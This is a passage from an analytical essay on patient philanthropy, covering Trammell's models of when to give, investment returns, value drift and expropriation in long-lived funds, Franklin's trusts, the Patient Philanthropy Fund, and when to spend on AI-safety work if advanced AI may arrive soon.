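A smaller patient fund can grow for longer before its own spending makes the next pound less useful. In both of Trammell's papers, the relative gain from patience therefore has no upper limit as the patient donor's share falls towards zero. Even a slight difference in discount rates separates the donors into early and late funders. But the largest gains require the longest waits, so they depend most on the fund lasting for centuries with its aims intact.

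Trammell's estimates of how long to wait depend on the donor's aim. A perfectly patient donor to a narrow cause with one other funder, equally large and ordinarily impatient, should start spending after about 50 years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait until the fund owns a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take around a thousand years. For example, a fund that starts with a hundred-millionth of global wealth and grows two percentage points faster than global wealth would need about 800 years to reach a tenth. Trammell acknowledges that such a fund would probably never grow that large. The policy has the highest expected value because the rare successes would be so large, but it will appeal only to donors willing to accept almost certain failure.

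Patient donors can gain by waiting because other people's impatience keeps interest rates high, but that impatience might not last. If patient savers came to own most of the world's capital, they would push rates down until waiting was no longer worthwhile. Trammell sees this as a reason to save while rates are still high.

Laws that make charities spend faster would also limit the gains from waiting. In 2020, Americans had almost $150 billion in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money committed to charity until the donor chooses a recipient. Critics call this hoarding, and in 2021 two US senators, Angus King and Charles Grassley, introduced a bill to speed up payments. In Trammell's model, patient donors who think others are spending too quickly can reasonably hold money back. A fund that earns 5% and has to pay out 5% a year never grows, so a minimum at that level would remove most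 of the advantage of waiting.

### Gifts that may grow faster than a fund

Some gifts produce further benefits, so giving early might itself be a good investment. Health and education raise people's incomes, for instance, and a cash grant can pay for a metal roof that saves its owner the cost of rethatching. A commenter replying to Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, cited trials that put the yearly return on such a roof at 19% or more.

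A high return doesn't necessarily compound. If a £100 roof saves its owner £19 a year for 20 years, the savings are worth £240 today at a 5% interest rate, which makes the roof an excellent gift. But the family will probably spend most of the £19 on food and other needs, so the benefit doesn't keep growing at 19%. A donor who instead invests the £100 at 5% could buy 5% more roofs next year, unless the opportunity has gone by then.

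When Wiblin and colleagues asked about the wider effects of such gifts, Trammell replied that for giving now to be better, these effects would have to grow faster than the interest rate for as long as the fund could last. The effects of a single school would then eventually dominate the local economy. More plausibly, the benefits grow quickly for a while and then at the same rate as everything else. For the first 60 years, a benefit that grows by 20% a year for ten years and 2% a year afterwards is larger than a fund that starts at the same size and earns 5% a year. After that, the fund is larger. This comparison slightly favours the fund because it ignores what people gain along the way.

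Recruiting other donors is a stronger candidate, because a successful movement can grow much faster than the stock market. Trammell counts this as investment only if the recruits are patient too, since the growth stops if they spend all their money the following year. The donor also has to subtract whatever good the recruits would have done anyway, and the people who are easiest to recruit were probably already inclined to give. Wiblin worried that a movement that spent everything on recruitment would look like a Ponzi scheme and would never learn how to help anyone. Trammell agreed that some early spending is worthwhile because the movement learns from it, and expected a movement to spend more once growth became difficult.

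Research is similar, but its timing matters more. Suppose a donor plans to give in 100 years, and a 20-year research project would make the gift 20% more effective. The project might cost a tenth of the fund if paid for now. In year 80, at the same price, it would cost about 0.2% of the fund if the fund had grown at 5% a year. The donor should therefore wait to pay for the research, unless the results could change the date of the gift or would take longer to produce than the donor expects.

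### Opportunities that disappear or improve

The best opportunities to help may run out. Childhood vaccination and iodised salt were among the most cost-effective ways to save lives in the 1960s, and most of that work is now done. Bouchard gives the example of a $10 billion fund. If it were given today to charities that save a life for $5,500, it would save about 1.8 million people. If it were invested at 7% for a century, it would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries were by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only 1.16 million people.

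In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by 7.5% a year, just faster than the fund grows. That can't continue once poor countries have caught up. If the cost rose by 2% a year from then on, the fund would overtake the immediate gift within another ten years. In a reply to Bouchard, Trammell made the general point that the case for patience can hold even if giving now is better than giving in exactly 100 years. The result depends heavily on the fund's return. At 5%, the fund would save only 175,000 people after a century and would need about 80 more years to match the immediate gift.

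Recent costs don't show whether good giving opportunities are disappearing. In the 2020 interview, Trammell pointed out that the cost of saving a life through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell had fallen from about $3,400 to $2,000. Bouchard gave a range of $3,000 to $5,500 for 2025.

Donors may also find better uses for money as knowledge improves. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have known that bed nets prevent malaria. The *Investing to give report* by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, describes the change in cost-effectiveness over time as the most important argument for giving later, and also the most uncertain. Much of the expected improvement comes from learning that will happen whether or not the donor gives now. If this learning makes each pound 1% more effective every year, it helps the patient donor as much as an extra percentage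 point of investment return.

Future donors and governments will be richer too, and may fund the cause themselves. Trammell answers that a patient fund does most of its good in the futures where they don't. If there is a two-thirds chance that others will make the fund worthless, its expected value falls by two thirds, and an advantage to waiting of 2% a year makes up for that in 55 years. This assumes the chance is fixed. If other funders become more likely to step in each year, the effect is like a higher discount rate, and waiting might never be better than giving now.

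None of this is easy to apply to existential risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or evidence shows how the cost of reducing such risks will change.

### The claims of people who need help now

Bouchard also argues that poor people could invest the money themselves. If they received the $10 billion today and put it in the same index fund, they or their heirs would have the same $8.68 trillion in a century, and they would control it throughout. If they would rather spend it on food and medicine, spending probably does them more good. A foundation that holds the money on their behalf therefore overrules their wishes.

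Trammell replied that people discount their own future welfare and care less about their descendants than about themselves. He argued that a donor should do what is best for the recipients and their descendants together, and so be more patient than the recipients would be. A family that received the money today would probably consume most of it before the great-grandchildren were born. This is a fair answer if the great-grandchildren's interests count equally. But the donor would be deliberately giving less to people in severe poverty to help people who will probably be much richer.

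In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Harry Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save people. Lloyd admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view. If the view is right, a donor's ρ should be positive even when there is no risk of losing the money, and a ρ of 2% would cancel the whole advantage in Trammell's example. Trammell accepts that patient philanthropy would be a mistake if ethics includes pure time preference, or if duties to future generations are weak enough.

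A donor can account for a duty to people alive now without using a discount rate. For example, they might feel obliged to give a tenth of their income to people in need today but free to invest anything beyond that. The rule for when to give would then apply only to the rest.

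## Estimating returns, value drift and expropriation for long-lived funds

A donor who wants to wait needs to estimate what a fund will earn and how likely it is to fail. At 5% a year, £1 grows to £131 in a century, but if losses reduce the return to 3%, it grows to only £19. Apart from extinction, the main threats are value drift, in which a donor or fund stops pursuing its original aims, and expropriation, the loss of a fund's assets to taxes, seizure, changes in law, fraud or war.

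### What a fund can expect to earn

The most widely used record of long-run returns is *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026), which covers 35 markets and goes back to 1900. The return on shares worldwide is a better guide than the American return that investors often quote, because the United States did unusually well and nobody in 1900 could have been sure that it would. The *Yearbook* puts the American return at 6.6% a year after inflation. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, using the previous year's data, gives the worldwide return as 5.2%.

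| Investment | Yearly return after inflation | £1 after a century |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 6.6% | £596 |
| World shares | 5.2% | £159 |
| World shares, 0.2-point fee | 5.0% | £131 |
| World shares, 1-point fee | 4.2% | £61 |
| US government bonds | 1.6% | £4.90 |
| US Treasury bills | 0.5% | £1.65 |

A 5% return is therefore a reasonable estimate for a low-cost global index fund if the next century resembles the last. Some investors do better. Binfarè and Zimmerschied (2023) found in *Investing with Purpose* that large American foundations earned about 1% a year more than the risks they took would explain. Larger and more sophisticated foundations performed better, so a small fund shouldn't count on the same advantage.

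Records that leave out failed markets make shares look safer than they are. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann tried to correct for this in 1999 by collecting data on 39 stock markets, including several that had closed for years. Excluding dividends, American shares returned 4.3% a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty later used returns from 39 developed countries since 1841 to estimate that an investor who holds a diversified portfolio of shares for 30 years has a 12% chance of losing money after inflation.

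The world index is less affected by this bias because it includes Russia and China, where investors lost everything after the revolutions of 1917 and 1949. A donor who subtracts an allowance for nationwide confiscations from the world return therefore counts some losses twice.

The kind of average a source reports also matters. Òscar Jordà and colleagues, in *The Rate of Return on Everything* (2019), collected returns on shares, housing, bonds and bills in 16 rich countries since 1870. The simple average of yearly returns on shares was 6.88%, but money left invested grew by only 4.66% a year. The two differ because, when returns compound, a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A fund that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% has lost a quarter of its value, though its simple average return is zero.

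Over a century, £1 grows to £776 at the simple average return and to £95 at the compound rate. If each year's return is independent of the last, £776 is the average of all possible outcomes, pulled up by a few very lucky centuries, and £95 is close to the median. Dimson and colleagues report compound rates, so a donor who uses their figures shouldn't subtract anything more for volatility.

In the same data, housing had a slightly higher simple average return than shares and less than half the volatility, so its compound return was much higher, at 6.6%. But the volatility figures come from national indices, so they understate the risk to a fund that owned a few hundred houses. The fund would also have to manage those houses.

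Even 126 years is a small sample. If returns typically vary by about 17 percentage points from year to year, the standard error of the long-run average is 1.5 points. The true figure could easily be 3.5% or 6.5%, which would turn £1 into £31 or £543 over 100 years.

Paul Marsh, one of the yearbook's authors, expects balanced portfolios to grow more slowly than in the past half century, according to Investment Officer. But safe investments now pay much more than they used to. The 2.95% real yield on American inflation-linked bonds in late 2026 is nearly twice the historical return on ordinary government bonds. If a fund could reinvest at that rate throughout, it could more than double its money in 30 years without owning any shares.

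### How AI could change the estimate

AI could push returns far above any in the historical record, since the owners of capital would receive most of the income from full automation. It could also make savings worthless, either by killing everyone or by making everyone so rich that donations no longer matter. In a 2020 essay on the philanthropic discount rate, Michael Dickens put the yearly chance of such an outcome at between 0.001% and 3%. The 3% figure comes from a forecast that gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2043, and it assumes that general AI would always make money useless in one of these two ways. A 50% chance within ten years would give 6.7% a year by the same method.

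A high return wouldn't by itself justify waiting, because the same growth would make future recipients richer.

Shares in AI companies would not necessarily do best. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market's value in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, yet Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares outperformed both the market and shares in the newer technologies that competed with railways. Investors can pay too much for shares in a technology even if it changes the world. With a global index fund, they don't have to guess which shares will do best, although they would miss profits that stayed in private companies.

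### How quickly people stop giving

Most evidence on value drift concerns individuals in the effective altruism movement. Dickens collected three rough measures in 2020. Surveys from 2014 to 2018 suggested that about 60% of people were still involved after four or five years, or a loss of 10% to 12% a year. One person who polled their own contacts found that 45% remained after five years, or a loss of 15% a year. 40% of people who signed the Giving What We Can pledge, usually a promise to give 10% of their income to effective charities, didn't report keeping it in 2018. Dickens settled on a drift rate of around 10% a year.

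These figures may overstate drift, because people who ignore a survey may still be giving, or understate it, because people who answer surveys about effective altruism are probably the most committed.

In Giving What We Can's donation records, about 59% of pledgers report a gift in their first year. That share falls over time, but those who continue give more. In 2015 the organisation assumed that giving per pledger would decline by 5% a year, but it later found that average giving had risen, even after inflation. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated an average pledger's lifetime donations and concluded that each dollar the organisation spent had led to $6 for highly effective charities.

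Suppose 100 pledgers each give £2,000, and five years later 60 of them each give £3,500. The number of donors has fallen by 40%, but total giving has risen by 5%. Giving can rise despite drift because many pledgers are young, and a tenth of their income grows as their pay rises. If all 100 had kept giving at the new level, the total would have been £350,000 instead of £210,000. Counting donors therefore overstates the loss of money so far, but total donations don't show how much more people would have given if nobody had stopped.

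For someone deciding whether to wait, the data mainly show that it's risky to invest in a personal account and plan to donate later. With a 5% return and a 10% yearly chance of losing the motivation to give, the expected donation shrinks by 5.5% a year and falls by 43% in a decade. The donor can avoid most of this risk by transferring the money to a charity or donor-advised fund now and choosing the final recipient later.

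### Foundations that leave their founders' aims

Institutions drift more slowly than people, but nobody has measured by how much. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell described taking "a cursory look" at foundations and similar institutions from the past thousand years. Among those that had fairly clear values and were meant to last a long time, Trammell very tentatively estimated that 0.5% a year failed through drift or expropriation. Dickens adopted the same rate and noted that nations also seem to disappear at about 0.5% a year. At that rate, a fund has a 61% chance of lasting a century with its aims intact and a 0.7% chance of lasting a millennium.

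The true rate could be higher, because institutions that failed long ago left fewer records, and some survived by changing what they stood for. The Catholic Church has lasted, for example, but its teaching has changed since the eleventh century. The rate could also be lower for a fund whose founders take drift more seriously than most donors have.

The Ford Foundation is the standard example of value drift. Edsel Ford set it up in 1936 with $25,000 for mostly local projects, and it became the world's largest philanthropic organisation after Henry Ford died in 1947 and left it a large block of company shares. It later supported liberal causes that the deeply conservative Henry Ford would have disliked. His grandson Henry Ford II resigned from its board in 1976 and complained that its staff didn't appreciate the capitalism that paid for their work.

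But Ford may not have given the foundation firm aims to depart from. The family made the gift largely because inheritance tax of more than $300 million would have forced it to sell shares and lose control of the company. The foundation might have found it harder to abandon a better-defined purpose.

John Olin, a conservative industrialist, learned from the Ford case and decided that his foundation shouldn't exist forever, and it closed in 2005. A closing date is probably the most reliable protection against drift, but a fund designed to wait for centuries can't use it.

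Rules that keep a fund faithful to its founder can also make it poorer. In his will, Alfred Nobel told his executors to put his fortune into "safe securities", which they took to mean mainly bonds and loans. Inflation and taxes then reduced the real value of the prizes. The Swedish parliament exempted the foundation from tax in 1946, and in 1953 the government let it invest freely in shares, but the prizes didn't recover their original real value until 1991.

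### How often funds lose their assets

Dickens estimated the risk of confiscation from an earlier edition of the investment yearbook. Between 1900 and 2018, governments expropriated investors nationwide in two of 23 major countries, Russia and China. The average rate was 0.07% per country per year, or 0.05% if larger markets count for more. With only two events, the data are compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 0.27%. Dickens doubled 0.05% to allow for seizures aimed at particular owners, and suspected that the resulting 0.1% was too high.

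An estimate of expropriation risk based on stock market data may be too low for a large charitable fund. Governments have often singled out endowments, which hold valuable property and have no living owner to defend them. Henry VIII's government closed around 800 religious houses in England and Wales between 1536 and 1540, and the French revolutionaries took the Church's property in 1789. Those data wouldn't include either event. A patient fund that came to own a visible share of the world's wealth would be an even more tempting target.

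Islamic waqfs provide a larger sample. A waqf is property that a donor sets aside permanently so that its income can support a mosque, hospital or other cause. Many waqfs have closed. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* quotes and disputes an argument that these closures exaggerate the danger, because one conquest can end thousands of waqfs at once. If such a conquest has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, a single waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If that waqf were split into a billion tiny ones and none survived, the chance of survival would look smaller than one in a billion.

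This is correct, but it means that the historical record provides much less information than the same number of independent institutions would. Oxford and Cambridge colleges that have lasted 500 years are no more independent of one another than the waqfs were, since they all benefited from the same country's stable property law. The critic mainly objects that Trammell seems to expect some special legal structure to make a charity last for centuries, when none exists. Founders who wanted permanence usually tried to secure it, so their failures are evidence against the idea that better planning would be enough.

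Dividing money among several funds in different countries can greatly reduce the chance of losing all of it. If ten funds each had a 0.5% yearly chance of failure, and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing within a century would be less than one in 10,000. The expected amount of money would be the same as with one fund.

### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year trusts

The best-known test of patient philanthropy is Benjamin Franklin's bequest of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give* traces the bequest to a 1784 parody in which the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour imagined Franklin leaving money to grow for hundreds of years, an idea Franklin liked.

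In a 1789 addition to his will, Franklin calculated that £1,000 given to each of Boston and Philadelphia, and lent at 5%, would become £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 and invest the rest for another hundred years, to reach £4,061,000. In 1990, Boston's fund contained about $5 million and Philadelphia's $2.3 million. At the exchange rate of Franklin's day, his forecast for each city was about $18 million, so Boston's fund reached 28% of the forecast and Philadelphia's 13%.

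If both cities spent three-quarters of the money halfway through, as Franklin planned, the funds grew by roughly 4.3% and 3.9% a year. American prices rose about fifteenfold over the two centuries, which leaves real returns of around 2.9% and 2.5%. The two trusts had the same founder, rules and starting date, but a difference of 0.4 percentage points a year left them with very different sums.

The trusts' money outlasted their original purpose. Franklin wanted it lent to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and could find two people to guarantee the loan. As apprenticeships became rarer, few people qualified, and the managers invested the money elsewhere. His descendants also went to court in the 1890s to claim the Philadelphia money, but lost. Both funds lasted 200 years, which is encouraging, but people remember them partly because they lasted, so their survival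 may not be typical.

### Laws against waiting

Legislators and judges have long distrusted money that grows for generations without being spent. When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left about £600,000 to accumulate until every son and grandson alive at his death had died. Parliament feared that the fortune would become dangerously large and passed a law in 1800 that limited such arrangements, usually to 21 years. Thellusson's own trust still ran until 1856, but legal costs and poor management consumed so much that his heirs received little more than the original sum.

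English charities can last forever, but the law normally stops them from accumulating income for more than 21 years. The rule doesn't cover increases in the price of shares, so a fund can keep growing if most of its return comes from capital gains. In the mid-twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, created trusts that were meant to grow for 500 to 1,000 years and eventually pay all of Pennsylvania's government expenses. In the 1970s, Pennsylvania's courts struck down the accumulation and ordered the trusts to pay out their income.

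American private foundations must also distribute about 5% of their assets each year. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that this rule encourages them to take more risk, because a foundation that invests conservatively will shrink. At historical American returns, a portfolio split equally between shares and government bonds earns about 4.1% a year after inflation. A foundation with this portfolio that pays out 5% a year would lose two-thirds of its real value in a century.

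Many foundations treat this minimum as their normal spending rate. Klausner (2003), in *When Time Isn't Money*, noted that the Gates Foundation, which then had $24 billion, was paying out about 5% a year even though Bill Gates was prepared to spend the whole endowment on distributing an AIDS vaccine once one existed. The payout rule made it harder to save for this. The rule doesn't apply to donor-advised funds, which partly explains why patient donors use them.

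### Putting the risks together

Dickens combined these risks into a yearly discount rate, although he warned that the numbers were only a starting point.

| Reason for discounting | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Economic collapse | unknown |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Institutional value drift | 0.5% |
| Change in giving opportunities | −10% to +10% |

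Leaving out the last row, Dickens gave a total of 0.5% to 2.3% for institutions, but the upper figures in the table add up to about 3.75%. The 2.3% upper limit is consistent with using an AI risk of 1.78%, which Dickens took from expert surveys, and adding nothing for extinction because the two risks overlap.

The last row matters most. If giving becomes 10% more effective each year as people learn, the discount rate is negative and the donor should wait. Dickens's best guess was a discount rate of 0.5% to 1% for donors who focus on global poverty, and a negative rate for those who support newer causes, where there is more to learn. He doesn't think either rate can last, because learning must eventually slow down. Value drift would then probably be the largest part of the long-run rate.

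Founders Pledge asked a narrower question. Its report imagines a donor called Mary, who can give $1 million today or invest it for ten years, and multiplies three factors:

later impact ÷ impact today = investment growth × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money still goes to high-impact causes. The report estimates that investing has a 70% chance of doing more good and does nine times as much on average, with a 90% range of 0.1 to almost 40 times.

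| Donor's aim | Chance that investing does more good | Average impact compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|
| Help the long-term future | 70% | 9 times |
| Reduce animal suffering soon | 60% | 4.2 times |
| Help people alive today | 50% | 2.1 times |

Most of the ninefold gain reflects experts' optimism that research might make giving far more effective, perhaps more than ten times as effective. Financial returns only double the money in ten years, before inflation. With a 5% real return, effectiveness would have to improve by about 19% a year to produce a ninefold gain over that period, nearly twice the fastest rate Dickens considered. Founders Pledge acknowledged that its survey had important limitations and that the experts disagreed.

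The two studies' apparent disagreement about value drift comes mainly from the length of time considered. Founders Pledge found drift to be the least influential factor, while Dickens thought it might be the largest in the long run. A 0.5% yearly risk removes 5% of a fund's expected value in ten years, but 39% in a century. *The case for investing to give later* (2020), by Sjir Hoeijmakers of Founders Pledge, also found it plausible that a fund could earn positive real returns and own a growing share of the economy after allowing for drift and expropriation.

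### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge used its research to create a fund that could wait centuries before spending its money. In an early proposal, Founders Pledge (2020) suggested giving the fund a separate legal identity and a fixed moral purpose: to do as much good as possible for all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. Founders Pledge left investing out of this purpose so that trustees could change strategy without changing the fund's values. Carefully chosen trustees would appoint their successors and decide when an opportunity was good enough to justify spending.

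The Patient Philanthropy Fund opened in October 2021 with $1 million (Founders Pledge, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*) and had $3,249,320 invested by late November 2026 (Founders Pledge, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*). It first invested in a low-cost global share index fund, and Founders Pledge pays all its running costs, so it avoids most of the fees in the earlier table. Its five-person management committee includes Trammell and Hoeijmakers.

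The committee makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund, to practise choosing recipients and build a record. In 2025 it gave $5,393, about 0.2% of the fund, to the evaluation group METR. It plans to make large grants only when it finds an exceptional opportunity.

The fund isn't yet independent. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) describes it as a special trust inside the British charity, which is its only trustee and has delegated management to the committee. One committee member, Luke Ding, is also a trustee of Founders Pledge. The trust ties the money to the fund's purpose but protects it less than the legal separation that Founders Pledge recommended in its own research. At the end of 2024 the parent charity had enough unrestricted cash for 19 months of operations, which is healthy for a charity but very short compared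 with how long the fund is meant to last.

When Founders Pledge launched the fund, it promised to make the fund independent once it reached $100 million, or after ten years if it had at least $10 million. To reach $10 million by October 2031, the fund would have to grow by about 26% a year from its present size, so it will need large new donations.

Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund, according to its *Founders Pledge* page on it, because it now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators that it has investigated and chosen to rely on. It still accepts donations for the fund, and the change wasn't a judgement that patient giving doesn't work.

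### Why the average can mislead

A simple way to allow for drift and expropriation is to subtract the yearly loss from the return. But donors don't know the loss rate, and averaging its possible values before compounding gives the wrong expected final value. For example, a fund that would otherwise earn 5% a year might be equally likely to lose zero or four percentage points of that return each year.

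| Years | No losses | 4 points lost | Average of the two | 2 points lost for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £4.32 | £1.35 | £2.83 | £2.43 |
| 100 | £131 | £2.70 | £67 | £19 |
| 200 | £17,293 | £7.30 | £8,650 | £369 |

After a century, the average is £67, more than three times what the donor would get if the loss were known to be two points. The hopeful case accounts for 98% of that average. The average chance of human survival depended mainly on the lower hazard rate for the same reason.

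For a small donor who cares only about the expected amount of good, £67 may be the right number. A donor who funds a whole cause should be more cautious, because extra money becomes less useful as the fund grows. If γ is 1, an equal chance of £131 or £2.70 is worth about £19 for certain, so uncertainty about the loss rate brings no gain. The same gamble is worth £8.30 if γ is 1.5 and £5.30 if γ is 2.

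The £67 average also depends on a 50% chance that the loss rate is zero, and no historical evidence supports a rate of zero. Replacing zero with Trammell's 0.5% lowers the average to £42. Keeping the zero-loss case but giving it a 10% chance lowers the average to £16.

Subtracting losses from the return can also make a gamble look like a steady cost. If the 4% is a yearly chance of losing everything, a fund has a 98% chance of ending the century with nothing. Its expected value is similar to that of a fund with a steady 4% loss, but a cautious donor would probably view the two very differently.

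Finally, a fund is most likely to survive in a peaceful and prosperous world, where people need its help least. If a pound does a quarter as much good in the hopeful case as in the other, the £131 counts as only £33. The average is then about £18, slightly less than the £19 when the loss is certain to be two points.

The donor doesn't have to commit to a full century. Suppose the yearly chance of losing everything is equally likely to be zero or 4%. If the fund survives for 30 years, the probability that the rate is 4% falls from 50% to 23%. The managers could also spend the money early if they saw a confiscation coming. They are less likely to save it from value drift, because managers whose values have changed may not think anything has gone wrong.

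## Timing spending on existential risk when AI may arrive soon

A fund that helps poor people can wait a century and probably still find someone to help, but a donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has a deadline, and nobody knows when it is. Money left over after a catastrophe is useless, and if advanced AI arrives safely, the danger the donor was saving to reduce has gone.

Suppose a fund grows by 7% a year, and the window for useful safety work has a 10% chance of closing each year. A donor who waits a year has £1.07 for every pound but only a 90% chance of being able to use it. The expected amount is 1.07 × 0.9, or about 96p, so waiting is worthwhile only if the cost of a given amount of safety falls by more than 3.7% a year. Over ten years the fund nearly doubles, but the chance that the window is still open drops to 35%, so costs would have to fall by more than 31% for waiting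 to be worthwhile. The table shows a five-year wait.

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Time until closure is as likely as not | Expected usable money per £1 | Change in costs at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | £1.20 | 20% rise |
| 5% | 14 years | £1.09 | 9% rise |
| 10% | 6.6 years | £0.83 | 17% fall |
| 20% | 3.1 years | £0.46 | 54% fall |

If costs stay the same, the donor should wait when the yearly chance of AI arriving is below 6.5% and spend when it is above. The same threshold applies to projects that take years to produce results. At a 10% yearly chance, a grant that takes three years to produce results has a 73% chance of being in time if made today and a 66% chance if made next year, so a year's delay still loses a tenth of the grant's expected value.

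The example assumes that leftover money is worthless. With a 10% chance of the window closing, waiting would be better if a leftover pound did at least 35% as much good as a pound spent on safety in time. Leftover money is unlikely to do that much good if AI makes money useless whether it goes well or badly.

### Whether later donors will have better opportunities

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that people in the future will probably be able to do more good with a given sum than people today. He defines the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Parfit had written that we live during the hinge of history, and MacAskill asks whether people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live.

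MacAskill uses base rates to question the claim that this century is decisive. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a person picked at random has about a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the person were in that group as if they were not. A clinical trial with a barely significant result gives a ratio of about three. The arguments that AI or engineered pathogens make this century decisive are informal, and people easily exaggerate the importance of their own time. MacAskill therefore thinks these arguments are more likely to be mistaken than correct.

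The other argument is that influentialness has been rising. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and probably thought slavery natural, so they would have done better to pass their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the theory of nuclear winter. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, later donors will spend money better than we can.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual, partly because all of humanity lives on one planet and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. After 10,000 years of 2% growth, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But both facts will probably hold for the next few centuries too, so they don't show that a donor should spend now rather than in 2126.

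In Trammell's model of giving, as MacAskill describes it, influentialness multiplies the good that a given amount of spending does at each date. Because a fund that earns 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, the present would have to be extraordinarily influential to justify spending everything now. The discount rate separately includes the yearly chance of extinction, or of some group permanently imposing its values on the future, so a donor can agree with MacAskill about influentialness and still want to spend quickly.

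Ord disputed the base rate in the comments on MacAskill's original 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* An early extinction rules out a later one, so earlier centuries should start with a higher probability. If such an event hasn't happened in n equal periods, one standard starting assumption gives it a chance of 1/(2n + 2) in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives one in 4,000 for this century. But roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Measuring history in lives instead of years raises the chance to about 2.5%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over four would then raise it to 10%.

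MacAskill replied that this result depends on when the counting starts, and that the same method would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord said he would use the method only for events that prevent later ones. He also objected that MacAskill's method assumes a long future and then concludes that extinction soon is almost impossible. Ord is right that one in 100 million is far too confident a starting point for a question this uncertain, though his own 2.5% also depends on how he measures history. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2023) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influentialness ambiguous.

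A donor doesn't need to settle this dispute. If the window has a 10% chance of closing each year, it has about one chance in 38,000 of staying open for a century, and each pound invested at 7% a year yields an expected 2.3p of usable money after that time. Donors in 2126 would have to be 43 times as effective to make up for that. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the yearly risk is only 0.1%, the expected amount rises to £79, nearly all of it from that case. As with value drift, a small chance of a very long wait can account for most of the average. This is a reason to save some of the money, but a poor reason to save all of it.

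MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had informally compared reasoning from base rates with detailed reasoning about trends, and thought reasoning about trends had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters didn't share many of his views.

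### Which kinds of work to do early

Some safety work loses value if it comes too early. In a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord called this nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger comes from a different kind of system, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done at that time might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

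Other work is more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible, and training is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. An hour spent on recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord suggested that labour used for growth or better direction might be worth ten times as much as other labour. He was less sure about research that must be done in stages, which might need an early start because extra staff can't do the last stage before the first.

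Ord therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then turning to specific risks. At the time, experts in surveys estimated that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He also allowed for some early research, partly because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to attract money or academics.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives a stronger reason for early research. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person makes more difference. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total, which will be much larger if AI comes later.

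Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. The relative value of the first kind is the product of three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival, how relevant today's work would be in each case, and how much total effort the later problem will receive compared with the earlier one. Using median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, this comes to

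0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They thought early arrival was only about a fifth as likely as later arrival, but their estimates implied that work preparing for it was worth over three times as much. The estimates varied so widely that combining the lowest ones gives a ratio of 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

A second model assumes that safety work attracts more safety work. Raising the effort so far by 1% then keeps total effort 1% higher until AI arrives, so the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate of the ratio between those amounts was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

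### A spending schedule for AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turn these considerations into a yearly budget. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can save, pay for research, or buy influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. With x for yearly spending, M for money, R for research and I for influence, their main estimates give

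yearly change in M = return × M − x_R − x_I

yearly change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

yearly change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

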